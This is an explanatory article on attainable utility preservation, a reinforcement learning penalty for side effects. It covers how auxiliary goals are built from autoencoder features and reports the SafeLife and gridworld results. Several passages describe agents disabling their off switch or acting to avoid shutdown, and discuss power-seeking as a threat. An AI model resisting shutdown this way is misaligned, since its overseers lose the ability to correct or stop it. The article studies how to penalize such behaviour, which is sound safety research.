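# Learned features as auxiliary goals in attainable utility penalties

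## What an attainable utility penalty is and why it needs auxiliary goals

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a reinforcement learning method for limiting side effects, the damage a program does to its surroundings while carrying out its task. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. An AUP agent earns reward for its task and receives a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals, which its designers never ask it to pursue. Alexander Turner proposed the method in a 2018 forum post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, and developed it with colleagues over the next four years. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents AUP as a method to use in the absence of a full solution to alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour match human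 interests.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing those other goals. Designers can draw them at random in a tiny simulated world but not in a large one, and since 2020 researchers have built them from features that a neural network learns by observing the world. The choice of features then determines which of the agent's effects count toward the penalty.

### States, rewards and values

A reinforcement learning problem consists of a world and an agent that acts in it one step at a time. At each step the world is in some state, which for a factory robot would include the positions of the robot, the machines and the workers. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that a reward function computes from the state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

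A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ to the power k. At γ = 0.996, the default in the first AUP experiments, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about two thirds as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.5 it counts for practically nothing, so the agent's choices depend almost entirely on nearby rewards.

The optimal value of a state, also called its attainable utility, is the expected discounted reward that the best possible policy would collect from there. It depends on the reward function, so a locked room has a high optimal value if the agent is rewarded for sitting still and a low one if it is rewarded for travel. The Q-function gives the expected discounted reward from taking a particular action in a state and then acting as well as possible for the same reward function. The difference between two Q-values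 for the same state is therefore how much more reward the agent can expect if it takes one action rather than the other. AUP compares every action with the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines the no-op as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step.

### The penalty

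*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) illustrates side effects with a robotic factory assistant that is rewarded only for reaching a certain spot. If an expensive press stands on the shortest path, the best policy for that reward is to drive through the press and destroy it. The designers can correct the reward function once they see the damage, but the correction won't restore the press. They want the robot to remain able to do the right thing after the correction, whatever that turns out to be, despite its early mistakes.

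Listing every forbidden act in advance is impractical because any action has many effects. Banning all irreversible change also fails because some tasks require it. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that can walk around a vase but can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban would rule out the omelette even if the robot's owner wanted one. A penalty that the agent weighs against its task reward can let it break the eggs while still discouraging it from breaking the vase.

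The form that matters for large environments comes from Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*:

$$P(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\left|Q_1(s,a) - Q_1(s,\varnothing)\right| + \dots + \left|Q_n(s,a) - Q_n(s,\varnothing)\right|\Big)$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,P(s,a)$$

Here P(s,a) is the penalty and R(s,a) is the ordinary reward for the task. The auxiliary set 𝓡 contains n auxiliary goals, which are reward functions used only for measurement. Q_1 to Q_n are the Q-functions for those goals, and ∅ is the no-op. Each term in the sum is the difference between how well the agent could pursue one of the goals after taking action a and after waiting one step. Dividing by n turns the sum into an average, and λ sets how heavily each unit of change is penalized.

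Suppose the auxiliary set holds two goals, one that rewards making widgets on the press and one that rewards a clean floor. After waiting for one step, the robot could collect 10 for widgets and 6 for the floor. After driving through the press, it could collect 2 and 6. The gaps are 8 and 0, which average 4, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.4. One step of a detour might leave the robot able to collect 9.9 and 5.9, for a penalty of 0.01. The robot takes the detour unless the shortcut earns a good deal more task reward.

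The designers do not need to know the correct reward function or include it in the auxiliary set. The penalty requires a Q-function for every auxiliary goal, which the agent has to learn from experience.

The one difference in the 2019 version of the formula is that it divides the summed gaps by the summed Q-values of doing nothing, so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change the penalty. The 2020 version divides only by the number of goals, so scaling up the auxiliary rewards also scales up the penalty.

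### Why gains cost as much as losses

The absolute value penalizes increases in the agent's abilities as much as decreases. It penalizes increases so that the agent can't avoid shutdown without penalty. Suppose people will switch the agent off if it does nothing. Once off, it can pursue no goal, so hiding in the factory raises its auxiliary Q-values relative to inaction. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to this increase. The absolute value also penalizes an agent for switching itself off when it would otherwise keep running.

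Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can impede desirable change more than penalizing losses does, and later papers differ on whether to penalize gains. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps AUP's step-by-step comparison with inaction but counts only negative changes, because it is concerned only with harm to the environment. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a paper on agents that accept correction and shutdown, uses the average absolute change across auxiliary utilities, so it counts gains as well as losses. One of those utilities can indicate whether the off switch is still within reach.

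Comparing with the no-op at every step is a separate decision. If the agent compared the present with the starting state, it would be penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and would gain by preventing them. If it compared the present with a world in which it had never acted, it could gain by undoing its own work. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that rescues a vase from disposal, collects the reward, and then throws the vase away to restore that world. Comparing at each step removes both incentives, but it can miss some side effects. Krakovna and colleagues note that on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, a driving agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

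### Random goals in small worlds

The 2019 experiments used five gridworlds, which are small simulated rooms made of squares. The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasts at most twenty steps. Each world tests for one kind of misbehaviour. The hidden score adds 1 for completing the task and subtracts 2 for the side effect.

The auxiliary goals carried no information about the task or the side effects. For each goal, the experimenters gave every state of the world a random reward between 0 and 1, and they used thirty goals by default. The agent learned the Q-functions in tables, with one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step, it moved the relevant entry in each table slightly towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It acted at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed its current best policy for another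 2,000.

| World | What the agent should avoid | No penalty | AUP, one step ahead | AUP, losses only, with planning | AUP with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Wedging a crate in a corner | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing human | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Correction | Disabling its off switch | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | passes | passes | passes | passes |
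| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a human | passes | passes | passes | passes |

The Correction world exposes a weakness in the formula. The agent is switched off after two steps unless it disables the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. Disabling the switch now has a Q-value of 1/(1−γ), which is 250 at γ = 0.996. Waiting one step has a Q-value of 249, because the Q-value is the return from acting optimally for the goal afterwards, which here means disabling the switch. The formula therefore measures a difference of 1, although the real difference between staying on and going off is about 250. The version that passes uses a perfect model of the world to simulate several steps of inaction after each option, by which time the switch has taken effect. The 2020 formula for large environments went back to the one-step comparison.

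Reaching the goal square ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal and incurs the full penalty even for finishing the task. In the 2019 version, that penalty is exactly λ, so the agent receives a net reward of 1 − λ for reaching the goal and never finishes if λ is above 1. Designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent begins to do useful work.

The agent did not need thirty goals; five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that optimal values are correlated across reward functions. Otherwise, one would expect to draw an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "leave the crate out of the corner". Intuitively, one event often affects many plans at once, as when an agent dies and can pursue none of them. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner said that there was no formal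 account of why this should hold at the time of the 2019 paper. The evidence was also limited in scope, since the worlds had only dozens of states and each contained a single side effect.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raised a different problem, which is that AUP measures what the robot can do, while a broken vase is bad because people can no longer use it. Turner agreed that convenience explains much of the choice, since designers know the robot's actions and nobody has a good way to write down a human's. The robot's abilities still matter to people as long as they can redirect it, because those abilities then set a rough minimum on what people can get from it. An agent that escapes their control could preserve all its own abilities and be of no use to them.

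### Power as an average over goals

The search for an explanation led to a formal definition of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the agent's average optimal value there over a distribution of reward functions, with two adjustments. They subtract the reward for the current state, over which the agent has no control, and they rescale the result so that it stays finite as γ approaches 1:

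$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent in a state it cannot leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can either stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and remain there has power 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If it can visit the neighboring state but must come straight back, its power is between 1/2 and 2/3.

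Before λ is applied, an action's AUP penalty is at least as large as the change it causes in the agent's average attainable utility over the auxiliary set, compared with doing nothing. This is because an average of absolute gaps is never smaller than the absolute gap between averages. The penalty can also be larger than that change. If one of two auxiliary goals becomes 3 units easier and the other 3 units harder, the average stays the same but the penalty is 3.

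The average depends on which goals go into it. Turner and colleagues give an extreme case: if the distribution contains only the reward function for being in the dead end, the dead end has maximal power. Similarly, in the factory example, the penalty for destroying the press was 0.4 with the widget goal in the auxiliary set, but it would be zero with only the clean-floor goal, although the robot would have lost exactly as much. Random rewards over every state largely avoid this problem because each state gets its own reward, so an action that cuts off many states will lower the best attainable reward for many goals.

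### Where random rewards stop working

That breadth makes them unusable in larger worlds. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced SafeLife, a test bed for side effects based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. SafeLife's levels are random, patterns can spread chaotically long after the agent has disturbed them, and there are billions of possible states.

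Learning a table of Q-values requires experience of every state. In the gridworlds, 6,000 episodes of up to twenty steps are enough to visit a few dozen states many times. The later SafeLife experiments trained each agent for five million steps, and even if every step had reached a new state, the agent would have seen well under one percent of the states. A neural network can usually learn from such a small share of the states because it generalizes. Two screens that differ by one cell probably have similar values, so experience of one helps the network estimate the other. But if each state has its own random reward, the reward on one screen carries no information about the reward on the next, and the network needs an impractical number of examples. Turner and colleagues call this extreme sample complexity.

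Auxiliary goals for SafeLife therefore have to depend on a few numbers computed from the agent's observations, rather than on the full state, so that similar scenes earn similar rewards. The 2020 experiments computed those numbers with an encoder, a neural network that learns to compress each observation.

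## How an encoder turns screens into auxiliary goals

In 2020 Turner and colleagues gave each SafeLife agent five million training steps. AUP used the first 1.1 million to build its penalty. For 100,000 steps, an agent acted at random while the program stored its screens, and an encoder learned from those screens to summarize each one as a single number. Over the next million steps, a Q-network learned how much of that number an agent could accumulate. A new agent then trained on the actual task for the remaining 3.9 million steps. Agents without a penalty trained on the task for all five million steps, so AUP had no advantage in experience.

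### Random play

The documentation for *SafeLife* lists nine actions. The agent can move in four directions, create or destroy a cell on any of its four sides, or do nothing. In the first stage, the agent picks one of the nine at random at every step, with equal probability. By default it trains on eight levels and spends the same number of steps in each, so the encoder gets 12,500 frames per level.

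The encoder learns only from frames that random play reaches. Four of the nine actions change cells directly, and patterns in SafeLife tend to collapse when disturbed. Wainwright and Eckersley note in *SafeLife 1.0* that even a random agent can clear unwanted patterns given enough time. The stored frames therefore probably show many boards in various stages of collapse and few with stable patterns built in the goal squares, since building them takes skill.

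One reviewer of the paper by Turner and colleagues asked how more or less exploration would change the auxiliary rewards. The published experiments kept exploration at 100,000 steps, so they did not test this. Another reviewer doubted that a long period of random exploration would be practical in more realistic settings. This is a serious concern, because a real factory robot acting at random for 100,000 steps would do much of the damage the penalty is supposed to prevent.

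### Compressing a frame

A rendered SafeLife screen is 350 by 350 pixels with three colour channels, or 367,500 numbers. Turner and colleagues first shrank it by average pooling, which replaces each small block of pixels with its mean. They also converted the colours to intensity, leaving one brightness value per pixel.

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder turns a picture into a short list of numbers, called latent features, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt picture as close to the original as the short list allows, so the pictures don't need labels. In the 2020 experiments, the encoder had six hidden layers that narrowed from 512 units to 128, and the decoder's layers widened in the reverse order. The number of latent features is called Z, and the default was Z = 1.

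In a variational autoencoder, the encoder outputs a bell curve for each picture instead of an exact code. The decoder then works from a number z drawn at random from that curve. For a picture x with D pixels, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sum_{d=1}^{D} x_d\log \hat{x}_d + (1-x_d)\log(1-\hat{x}_d) + \log C(\hat{x}_d)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where x_d is the brightness of pixel d, from 0 to 1, and x̂_d is the decoder's output for that pixel. The expression in the square brackets is the reconstruction term. It scores how probable the real picture is, given what the decoder produced. The KL term measures how far the picture's curve q lies from a standard bell curve p with mean 0 and variance 1. It acts as a charge for using the code, and a picture's code moves away from zero only if the better reconstruction is worth the charge.

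The function C comes from *The continuous Bernoulli* (Loaiza-Ganem and Cunningham, 2019). Researchers had commonly scored grey pixels with the Bernoulli distribution, which describes outcomes that are either 0 or 1. When it is applied to values in between, its probabilities no longer add up to one, and multiplying by C corrects this. C is smallest when the decoder outputs 0.5 and grows without limit as the output approaches 0 or 1, which pushes the decoder towards sharper pictures.

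The reconstruction term sums over pixels, weighting each equally. The agent's window is 25 cells by 25, so a single cell covers 0.16 percent of the picture and a block of four covers 0.64 percent. A feature improves the score by helping the decoder get many pixels right, whether or not it reflects what the agent can do or which cells a person would want to keep.

The paper's appendix lists 100 epochs (passes through the stored frames) for this training in its text but 50 in its table of settings. At 64 frames per update, that is about 156,000 or 78,000 updates. The discrepancy may not matter much, but anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose one of the figures.

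### From features to a reward

With Z = 1, the encoder's output is the auxiliary reward, so an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal gets a reward of 1.3 for being on a screen with a code of 1.3. The goal is to reach screens with high codes and stay on them. Nobody chose what those screens look like, and even whether a high code goes with a full board or an empty one is an accident of training.

With more features, each goal needs a rule for combining them. Turner and colleagues drew one weight per feature, uniformly between 0 and 1, and defined the reward as the weighted sum:

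$$R_i(s) = \phi_{i}\cdot E(s) = \phi_{i,1}E_1(s) + \dots + \phi_{i,Z}E_Z(s)$$

E(s) is the list of features for the screen in state s, and φ_i is the fixed set of weights for goal i. The paper calls φ_i a linear functional. If a screen has the features 1.2, −0.5, 0.3 and 2.0, and the weights are 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6, the reward is 1.08 − 0.05 + 0.12 + 1.2 = 2.35. A second goal would use the same four features with different weights. An early version of the work used sixteen features and one set of weights. The published experiments tried 1, 4, 16 and 64 features.

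However many goals the designers draw, all of them are blends of the same features. With only one feature, two goals can differ only by a positive multiplier, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The 2020 tests of larger auxiliary sets used two, four and eight goals but kept Z, the number of features, at 1. The extra goals were therefore at most rescaled copies of the first, and the extra Q-networks were trained to learn the same thing again. Those tests can't show what a more varied auxiliary set would do.

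### Skipping the autoencoder

Turner and colleagues also tested a variant with no autoencoder. It draws a random weight between 0 and 1 for every pixel of the shrunken frame, and the reward is the weighted sum of the pixels. It skips the random-play stage because there is no autoencoder to train on the stored frames. The Q-network learns during the first million steps, and the agent trains on the task for the other four million.

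The comparison is useful because it separates learned features from features in general, but the random projection is not entirely arbitrary, since all of its weights are positive and average one half. If 100 pixels each brighten by 0.1, the reward rises by about 5, and the random choice of weights changes that figure by only about 0.3 either way. The projection therefore roughly measures the brightness of the whole screen. If the weights could also be negative, the goal would be much less predictable.

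The variant also used a smaller penalty weight. The table of settings lists λ as 0.001 for the random projection and 0.1 for the encoder version. A smaller λ makes sense because a sum over many pixels can be much larger than a single code, but it means the comparison changes two things at once.

### Learning what the reward is worth

To learn the Q-values for the penalty, an agent plays SafeLife for a million steps with the encoder's output as its only reward. It learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO normally trains a second network to estimate the value of each state. Turner and colleagues changed that network to estimate a value for each action, which makes it a Q-network.

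The theory of AUP uses optimal Q-values, which this network only approximates. PPO estimates how well the current policy will do, so if the auxiliary agent is bad at raising the code, the estimates will reflect its poor performance. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* uses the learned Q-function in place of the optimal one, so it matters that the reward is easy to learn. The paper justifies the autoencoder on that ground, as a source of reward that has some structure and that a network can learn.

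On the web page for the talk by Turner and colleagues, Turner has since warned that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals, because reward adjusts a network's parameters and need not give the network a goal. This changes little about how the penalty works, because the penalty uses the Q-network's estimates and never runs the auxiliary policy. It therefore makes no difference whether that policy has high codes as a goal.

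The discount factor matters a great deal, and the case of γ = 0 shows why. The auxiliary reward depends on the current screen, and by the time the agent chooses an action that screen is already fixed. Write V̄(s,a) for the expected optimal value of the state that follows action a. Then

$$Q(s,a) = E(s) + \gamma\,\bar{V}(s,a)$$

$$\left|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\right| = \gamma\left|\bar{V}(s,a) - \bar{V}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

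The term E(s) is the same for both actions and cancels. At γ = 0 the right-hand side is zero, so no action incurs a penalty, however much it damages the board. Setting γ to zero therefore can't show how much the encoder contributes without any learning about the future. To measure that, an experimenter would have to give the reward for the next screen instead of the current one. The penalty at γ = 0 would then be the gap between the codes of two possible next screens.

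Turner and colleagues used γ = 0.97 for every network. If an action lowers the best code the agent can reach by 1 at every later step, the gap in Q-values is 0.97/0.03, or about 32. If it lowers the code for one step only, the gap is 0.97. The penalty is therefore much larger for lasting changes than for brief ones. The auxiliary goal's horizon was not chosen for this effect, but came from a difficulty in learning the main task. SafeLife takes points away when a finished pattern falls apart, and Wainwright and Eckersley found that with a higher γ, the expected gains and losses tended to cancel out and the agent had trouble exploring. With a lower γ, the agent protected the patterns it had already built and got stuck.

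### Training on the real task

After the million steps, the Q-network stops learning. A new agent then trains on the task with PPO. At each step, the program computes the penalty from the frozen network's Q-values.

λ rises in a straight line from 0.001 to 0.1 over the 3.9 million steps. (One passage of the paper has it starting at 0.01.) Early on, the agent pays almost nothing for side effects and learns to do the task. As the penalty grows, it can look for ways to earn the same reward with less disturbance. If the penalty were heavy from the start, the agent would not have time to adapt, and the no-op, which always has a penalty of zero, would be its best choice.

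The schedule differed for two tasks. Turner and colleagues gave all agents an extra million steps in the task with more green cells. In the task with random spawners, which keep producing new cells, agents first trained on easier levels without spawners. The autoencoder and the Q-network trained on both kinds of level.

Freezing the Q-network keeps the penalty from shifting while the agent learns to respond to it. But the Q-network has learned only from the boards that an agent chasing high codes came across. An agent doing the real task may build patterns that the auxiliary agent never built, and the network's estimates for those boards are extrapolations. Turner and colleagues suggest training the auxiliary Q-function and the task agent at the same time with off-policy learning, in which a network learns from another agent's experience. The training data would then include the task agent's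 boards too.

### Two descriptions of the same game

The encoder computes the reward from a shrunken picture of the screen, but the Q-network and the task policy, which learn from that reward, take SafeLife's internal representation as input. This is a grid that records what each cell is. According to the documentation, a cell can be frozen, movable or indestructible, can spawn new cells around it, and has one of eight colours. Both networks use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position on the grid.

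A difference that doesn't show up in the brightness of the shrunken frame can't affect the auxiliary reward. If a green cell and a yellow cell come out equally bright, swapping one for the other doesn't change the reward, even though the Q-network's input distinguishes them. The distinction can still affect the Q-values if it helps predict later screens. For instance, whether a cell is indestructible may not change the current reward but may strongly affect which screens the agent can bring about later.

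The internal grid helps the Q-network predict rewards, but the shrunken picture determines which outcomes are rewarded. A better Q-network can't restore a distinction that the encoder discards, unless that distinction has consequences that the encoder preserves.

A trial took about 6 hours on a graphics processor for the agent without a penalty and 8 hours for AUP. The random-projection variant took 7.5 hours, so most of the extra time did not come from training an autoencoder.

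### What one number can hold

We know exactly what a single feature captures in a simpler kind of autoencoder, a variational autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both linear. Its code is a weighted sum of pixels, and each rebuilt pixel is a constant plus a multiple of the code. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) proved in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that such an autoencoder, trained as well as possible, recovers the principal components of its data. If each frame is a point in a space with one axis per pixel, the first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most. The second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on.

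With one feature, their solution gives the code

$$z = \frac{\sqrt{v-\sigma^2}}{v}\;u\cdot(x-\mu)$$

where μ is the average frame, u is the first principal component, v is the variance of the frames along it, and σ² is the average variance in all the other directions. The code records how far a frame lies from the average along one line. It contains nothing about differences at right angles to that line.

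Suppose frames vary in only two ways, independently of each other. In half of them, 200 pixels are brighter by 0.5. In half of them, a green pattern of four pixels is brighter by 0.5. The first change has a variance of 12.5 and the second has a variance of 0.25, so the single feature tracks the 200 pixels and gives the green pattern no weight. Destroying the pattern would not change the code. If the two changes tended to happen together, the feature would give some weight to both.

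In SafeLife, much of the variation between frames probably comes from which of the eight levels the frame shows, since each has its own layout. A code that recorded only the level would be useless for the penalty, because nothing the agent does during a level changes which level it is. The code is also likely to track the agent's position, because the window is always centred on the agent and each step shifts every wall and cell on the screen. With such a code, most single moves would incur only a small penalty, since the agent can usually step back. Random play also destroys many cells over time, and if they tend to disappear together, the code might track how full the board is. This would be the most useful of the three for avoiding side effects, because a collapsed pattern is hard to restore. How much each contributes is a guess, and the code could mix all three into one number.

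The theorem applies only loosely to the SafeLife networks, which are deep and nonlinear and score pixels with the continuous Bernoulli, while the theorem assumes Gaussian noise. Lucas and colleagues say that the result about individual components does not hold in general when the encoder is nonlinear, even if the decoder stays linear. A nonlinear autoencoder can also map its one-dimensional code to a curve through the space of frames, so that different intervals of the code correspond to different levels and small changes within an interval describe what is happening in that level. Turner and colleagues speculate that one dimension may be too few to encode a large number of levels properly, which would make the reward noisier and harder to learn. That fits the idea that telling levels apart uses much of the code.

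The code may also carry no information about the screen. Lucas and colleagues study posterior collapse, in which the decoder stops using a feature and the encoder gives it the same bell curve for every picture. An autoencoder with many features can still work after losing a few, but if its only feature collapsed, the reward would be constant across screens. All actions would then have equal Q-values, and the only penalty left would come from errors in the Q-network.

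Turner has acknowledged not knowing what the code contains. After the paper came out, a reader asked whether the autoencoder would overlook small but important changes, such as the death of one person in a large population. Turner replied that they did not understand the autoencoder well enough to predict that, though they expected smaller changes in what the agent can attain to be harder to detect. The paper does not explain why a one-dimensional encoding gives a learnable reward, and in a post about the paper, Turner listed as an open question whether more features shouldn't have made the reward easier to learn. A simple check would be to feed the trained decoder a range of codes and look at the resulting pictures, which would show whether the code tracks the level, the agent's position or the state of the board.

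## What the SafeLife experiments found

The penalty built on that single number, whatever it recorded, reduced side effects on all four SafeLife tasks that Turner and colleagues tried. The reductions ranged from a quarter to nearly three quarters compared with an agent trained without a penalty. The agent kept or improved its reward on three of the tasks and lost some on the fourth. However, a random projection did nearly as well as the encoder on one task, and adding features or goals mostly made the results worse.

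### The game and its hidden score

In Conway's Game of Life, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three. A two-by-two block is stable because each of its cells has three living neighbours. If the agent removes one cell and walks away, the block grows back. If it removes two, the remaining cells have one neighbour each and die.

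The board also has walls, spawners, and crates that the agent can push. The agent sees a 25-by-25 window, which covers nearly all of the 26-by-26 boards that *SafeLife 1.0* uses for benchmarking.

In SafeLife, the agent earns three points for each new cell in a blue goal square, one for each red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit, which can stay shut until the agent has done enough of these tasks. Green cells don't affect the score. They often sit next to cells the agent has to build or destroy, so a careless agent tends to break them.

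The side effect score measures that damage, and the agent never sees it. Wainwright and Eckersley meant it only for testing, since an agent trained on it would learn to do well on the test rather than to be cautious in general. The program runs a copy of the level for the length of the episode with the agent doing nothing, then compares where the green cells are on the two boards. The *SafeLife 1.0* version averages each board over 1,000 further steps, so that a pattern that only flickers doesn't count as damage.

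The comparison uses the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest total movement needed to turn one board into the other. A perfect score is 0. Moving a cell by d squares adds tanh(d/5), which is 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five, and never more than 1. A cell that has vanished counts as 1. Destroying a block of four cells therefore adds 4, which fits Turner and colleagues' rule of thumb that disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

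### Tasks, agents and levels

In append-still-easy, the agent builds gray cells in the blue squares of a board where nothing changes unless the agent acts. Append-still has more green cells in the way. Append-spawn also has more green cells, plus spawners that scatter yellow cells. In prune-still-easy, the agent removes red cells.

Turner and colleagues compared five kinds of agent. Plain PPO, the baseline, and DQN (deep Q-network) trained on the task reward alone. DQN is an older algorithm that learns the task's own Q-function and picks the action with the highest estimate. Two other agents had the AUP penalty, one with a one-number encoder and one with the random projection of pixels. The fifth agent, which the paper calls Naive, was penalized roughly one point for every cell that differed from its starting state.

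For each task, the experimenters generated four sets of eight random levels. PPO fails to learn from a single level, so each agent trained on all eight levels of a set in random order. Three sets had five random seeds and one had three, which makes 18 runs per task for every agent except DQN, which skipped the set with three seeds. The experimenters tuned the settings on append-still-easy alone and changed only the training schedules for the other tasks. This counts in the method's favour, because they could not have fitted the penalty to the harder boards.

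Every agent was also scored on the eight levels it had trained on, so the main comparison measures side effects on familiar levels and doesn't show how an agent would behave on new ones.

### Results on each task

The percentages compare each agent with plain PPO at the end of training.

| Task | AUP side effects | AUP reward | Random projection | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | higher | Side effects similar to DQN's, reward similar to Naive's | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
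| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about equal | Matches PPO on both | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-still | 63% | lower | Slightly worse than AUP on both | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | 52% of side effects, reward equal to AUP's | Usually no reward at all |

Append-still-easy gives the clearest result, but the experimenters also chose the settings on this task. PPO took 2 million steps to level off. The AUP agent started on the task at step 1.1 million, caught up with PPO by step 2.5 million and was ahead by step 2.8 million. DQN learned more slowly than either but eventually earned more reward than AUP.

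The weak result on prune-still-easy is surprising, since the task is easier than append-spawn. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the agent has to destroy cells to earn its reward. If the encoder's output changes when cells disappear, whatever their colour, the penalty for removing a red cell would be about the same as for removing a green one, and the agent would have little reason to treat them differently.

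On append-still, part of the 63 percent improvement may come not from better judgment but from the agent getting less done, which gives it fewer chances to break things. By step 6 million its episodes lasted about 780 steps on average, compared with 472 for PPO. The game ends an episode at about 1,000 steps, and *SafeLife 1.0* treats reaching that limit as a sign that the agent is too cautious or too inept to finish.

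That explanation fails on append-spawn, where the AUP agent earned more reward than PPO, did less than half the damage and finished in two thirds of the time. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because the agent has to work around changes to the board that it didn't cause.

Naive did poorly on boards with spawners, where its penalty grows whatever the agent does, and the agent wandered without earning any reward. In the three tasks without spawners, its penalty nearly matches the hidden score because only the agent can change a green cell. Naive also penalizes harmless changes. Turner and colleagues report that AUP agents could push crates around with little penalty, while the Naive penalty restricted its agents.

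The published paper gives conflicting accounts of how the random projection performed on append-spawn. One sentence lists it among the agents that did extremely poorly, but a few lines later the paper reports that it matched AUP's reward and removed 48 percent of PPO's side effects. The first statement looks like a leftover from an earlier version, in which the projection failed to learn the task. The paper's discussion and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, both say that the projection worked well on append-spawn.

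If so, a goal that mostly tracks the brightness of the screen removed about half of the damage on the hardest task, and the learned encoder removed another 13 points. The difference was also slight on append-still. The encoder did clearly better on append-still-easy and modestly better on prune-still-easy. Learned features helped, but a good part of the benefit came from penalizing changes in the value of almost any simple goal.

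### How stable the numbers are

An earlier version of the paper, which used three trials per task, reported much better results for AUP. In it, Turner and colleagues reported that AUP had less than a twentieth of PPO's side effects on append-still-easy and that its episodes on append-still were half as long as PPO's. In the published version, which used more runs, AUP had 27.8 percent of PPO's side effects on append-still-easy, and its episodes on append-still were longer than PPO's. The earlier version also gives the final λ as 0.01, where the published one has 0.1, so the number of runs may not be the only thing that changed.

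For the same task and settings, AUP's side effects were 27.8 percent of PPO's in the main comparison but 52 percent in a separate sweep of settings. The sweep used three sets of levels and averaged the last 100 episodes. AUP's performance is sensitive to which random levels it gets, according to the appendix, and this could explain much of the gap. On this task, AUP removed roughly half to three quarters of the damage.

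One reviewer worried that an agent might learn to satisfy its single auxiliary goal while doing more damage as training went on. The researchers responded by extending training from 5 million to 15 million steps for three seeds per task. AUP's side effect score fell by 24 percent on append-still-easy, 53 percent on append-still and 12 percent on prune-still-easy, but rose by 17 percent on append-spawn. In their reply, which the NeurIPS conference published with the paper, the researchers concluded that AUP does not overfit in this way, though this holds for only three of the four tasks.

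The penalty affects only the behaviour the agent ends up with, and does nothing to prevent mistakes during training.

### More features and more levels

Turner and colleagues then varied the settings on append-still-easy. Each cell below gives the side effect score and then the reward, averaged over fifteen runs. Z is the number of features, and "unlimited" means that each episode uses a new level.

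| Levels | PPO | Z = 1 | Z = 4 | Z = 16 | Z = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.25 / 31.4 | 2.19 / 30.9 | 2.52 / 32.1 | 2.91 / 35.4 | 2.49 / 25.6 |
| 16 | 4.45 / 31.6 | 2.89 / 25.3 | 3.41 / 30.7 | 4.25 / 28.1 | 3.95 / 27.9 |
| 32 | 4.12 / 33.5 | 3.01 / 25.5 | 3.39 / 27.7 | 3.93 / 29.3 | 4.05 / 26.9 |
| Unlimited | 5.04 / 32.1 | 3.93 / 26.1 | 4.22 / 30.7 | 3.95 / 32.0 | 4.16 / 29.5 |

Every AUP setting had a lower side effect score than PPO on the same number of levels, though with 32 levels and 64 features the difference was only 0.07. AUP with a single feature had the lowest score for every number of levels, which surprised the researchers.

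A single feature also earned less reward than 4 or 16 features in every row. A heavier penalty would reduce both damage and reward. Because the sweep kept the final λ at 0.1 for every Z, the one-feature agent may simply have faced an effectively stronger penalty. Tuning λ separately for each Z would settle this, because one could then compare damage at equal reward.

The bottom row is the paper's closest test of performance on unfamiliar boards. With one feature, AUP removed 48 percent of PPO's side effects on 8 levels, 35 percent on 16, 27 percent on 32 and 22 percent on unlimited levels. Its reward fell from 98 percent of PPO's on 8 levels to 81 percent on unlimited levels. With 16 features and unlimited levels, it removed 22 percent of the side effects without losing reward, which is more encouraging for environments that don't repeat.

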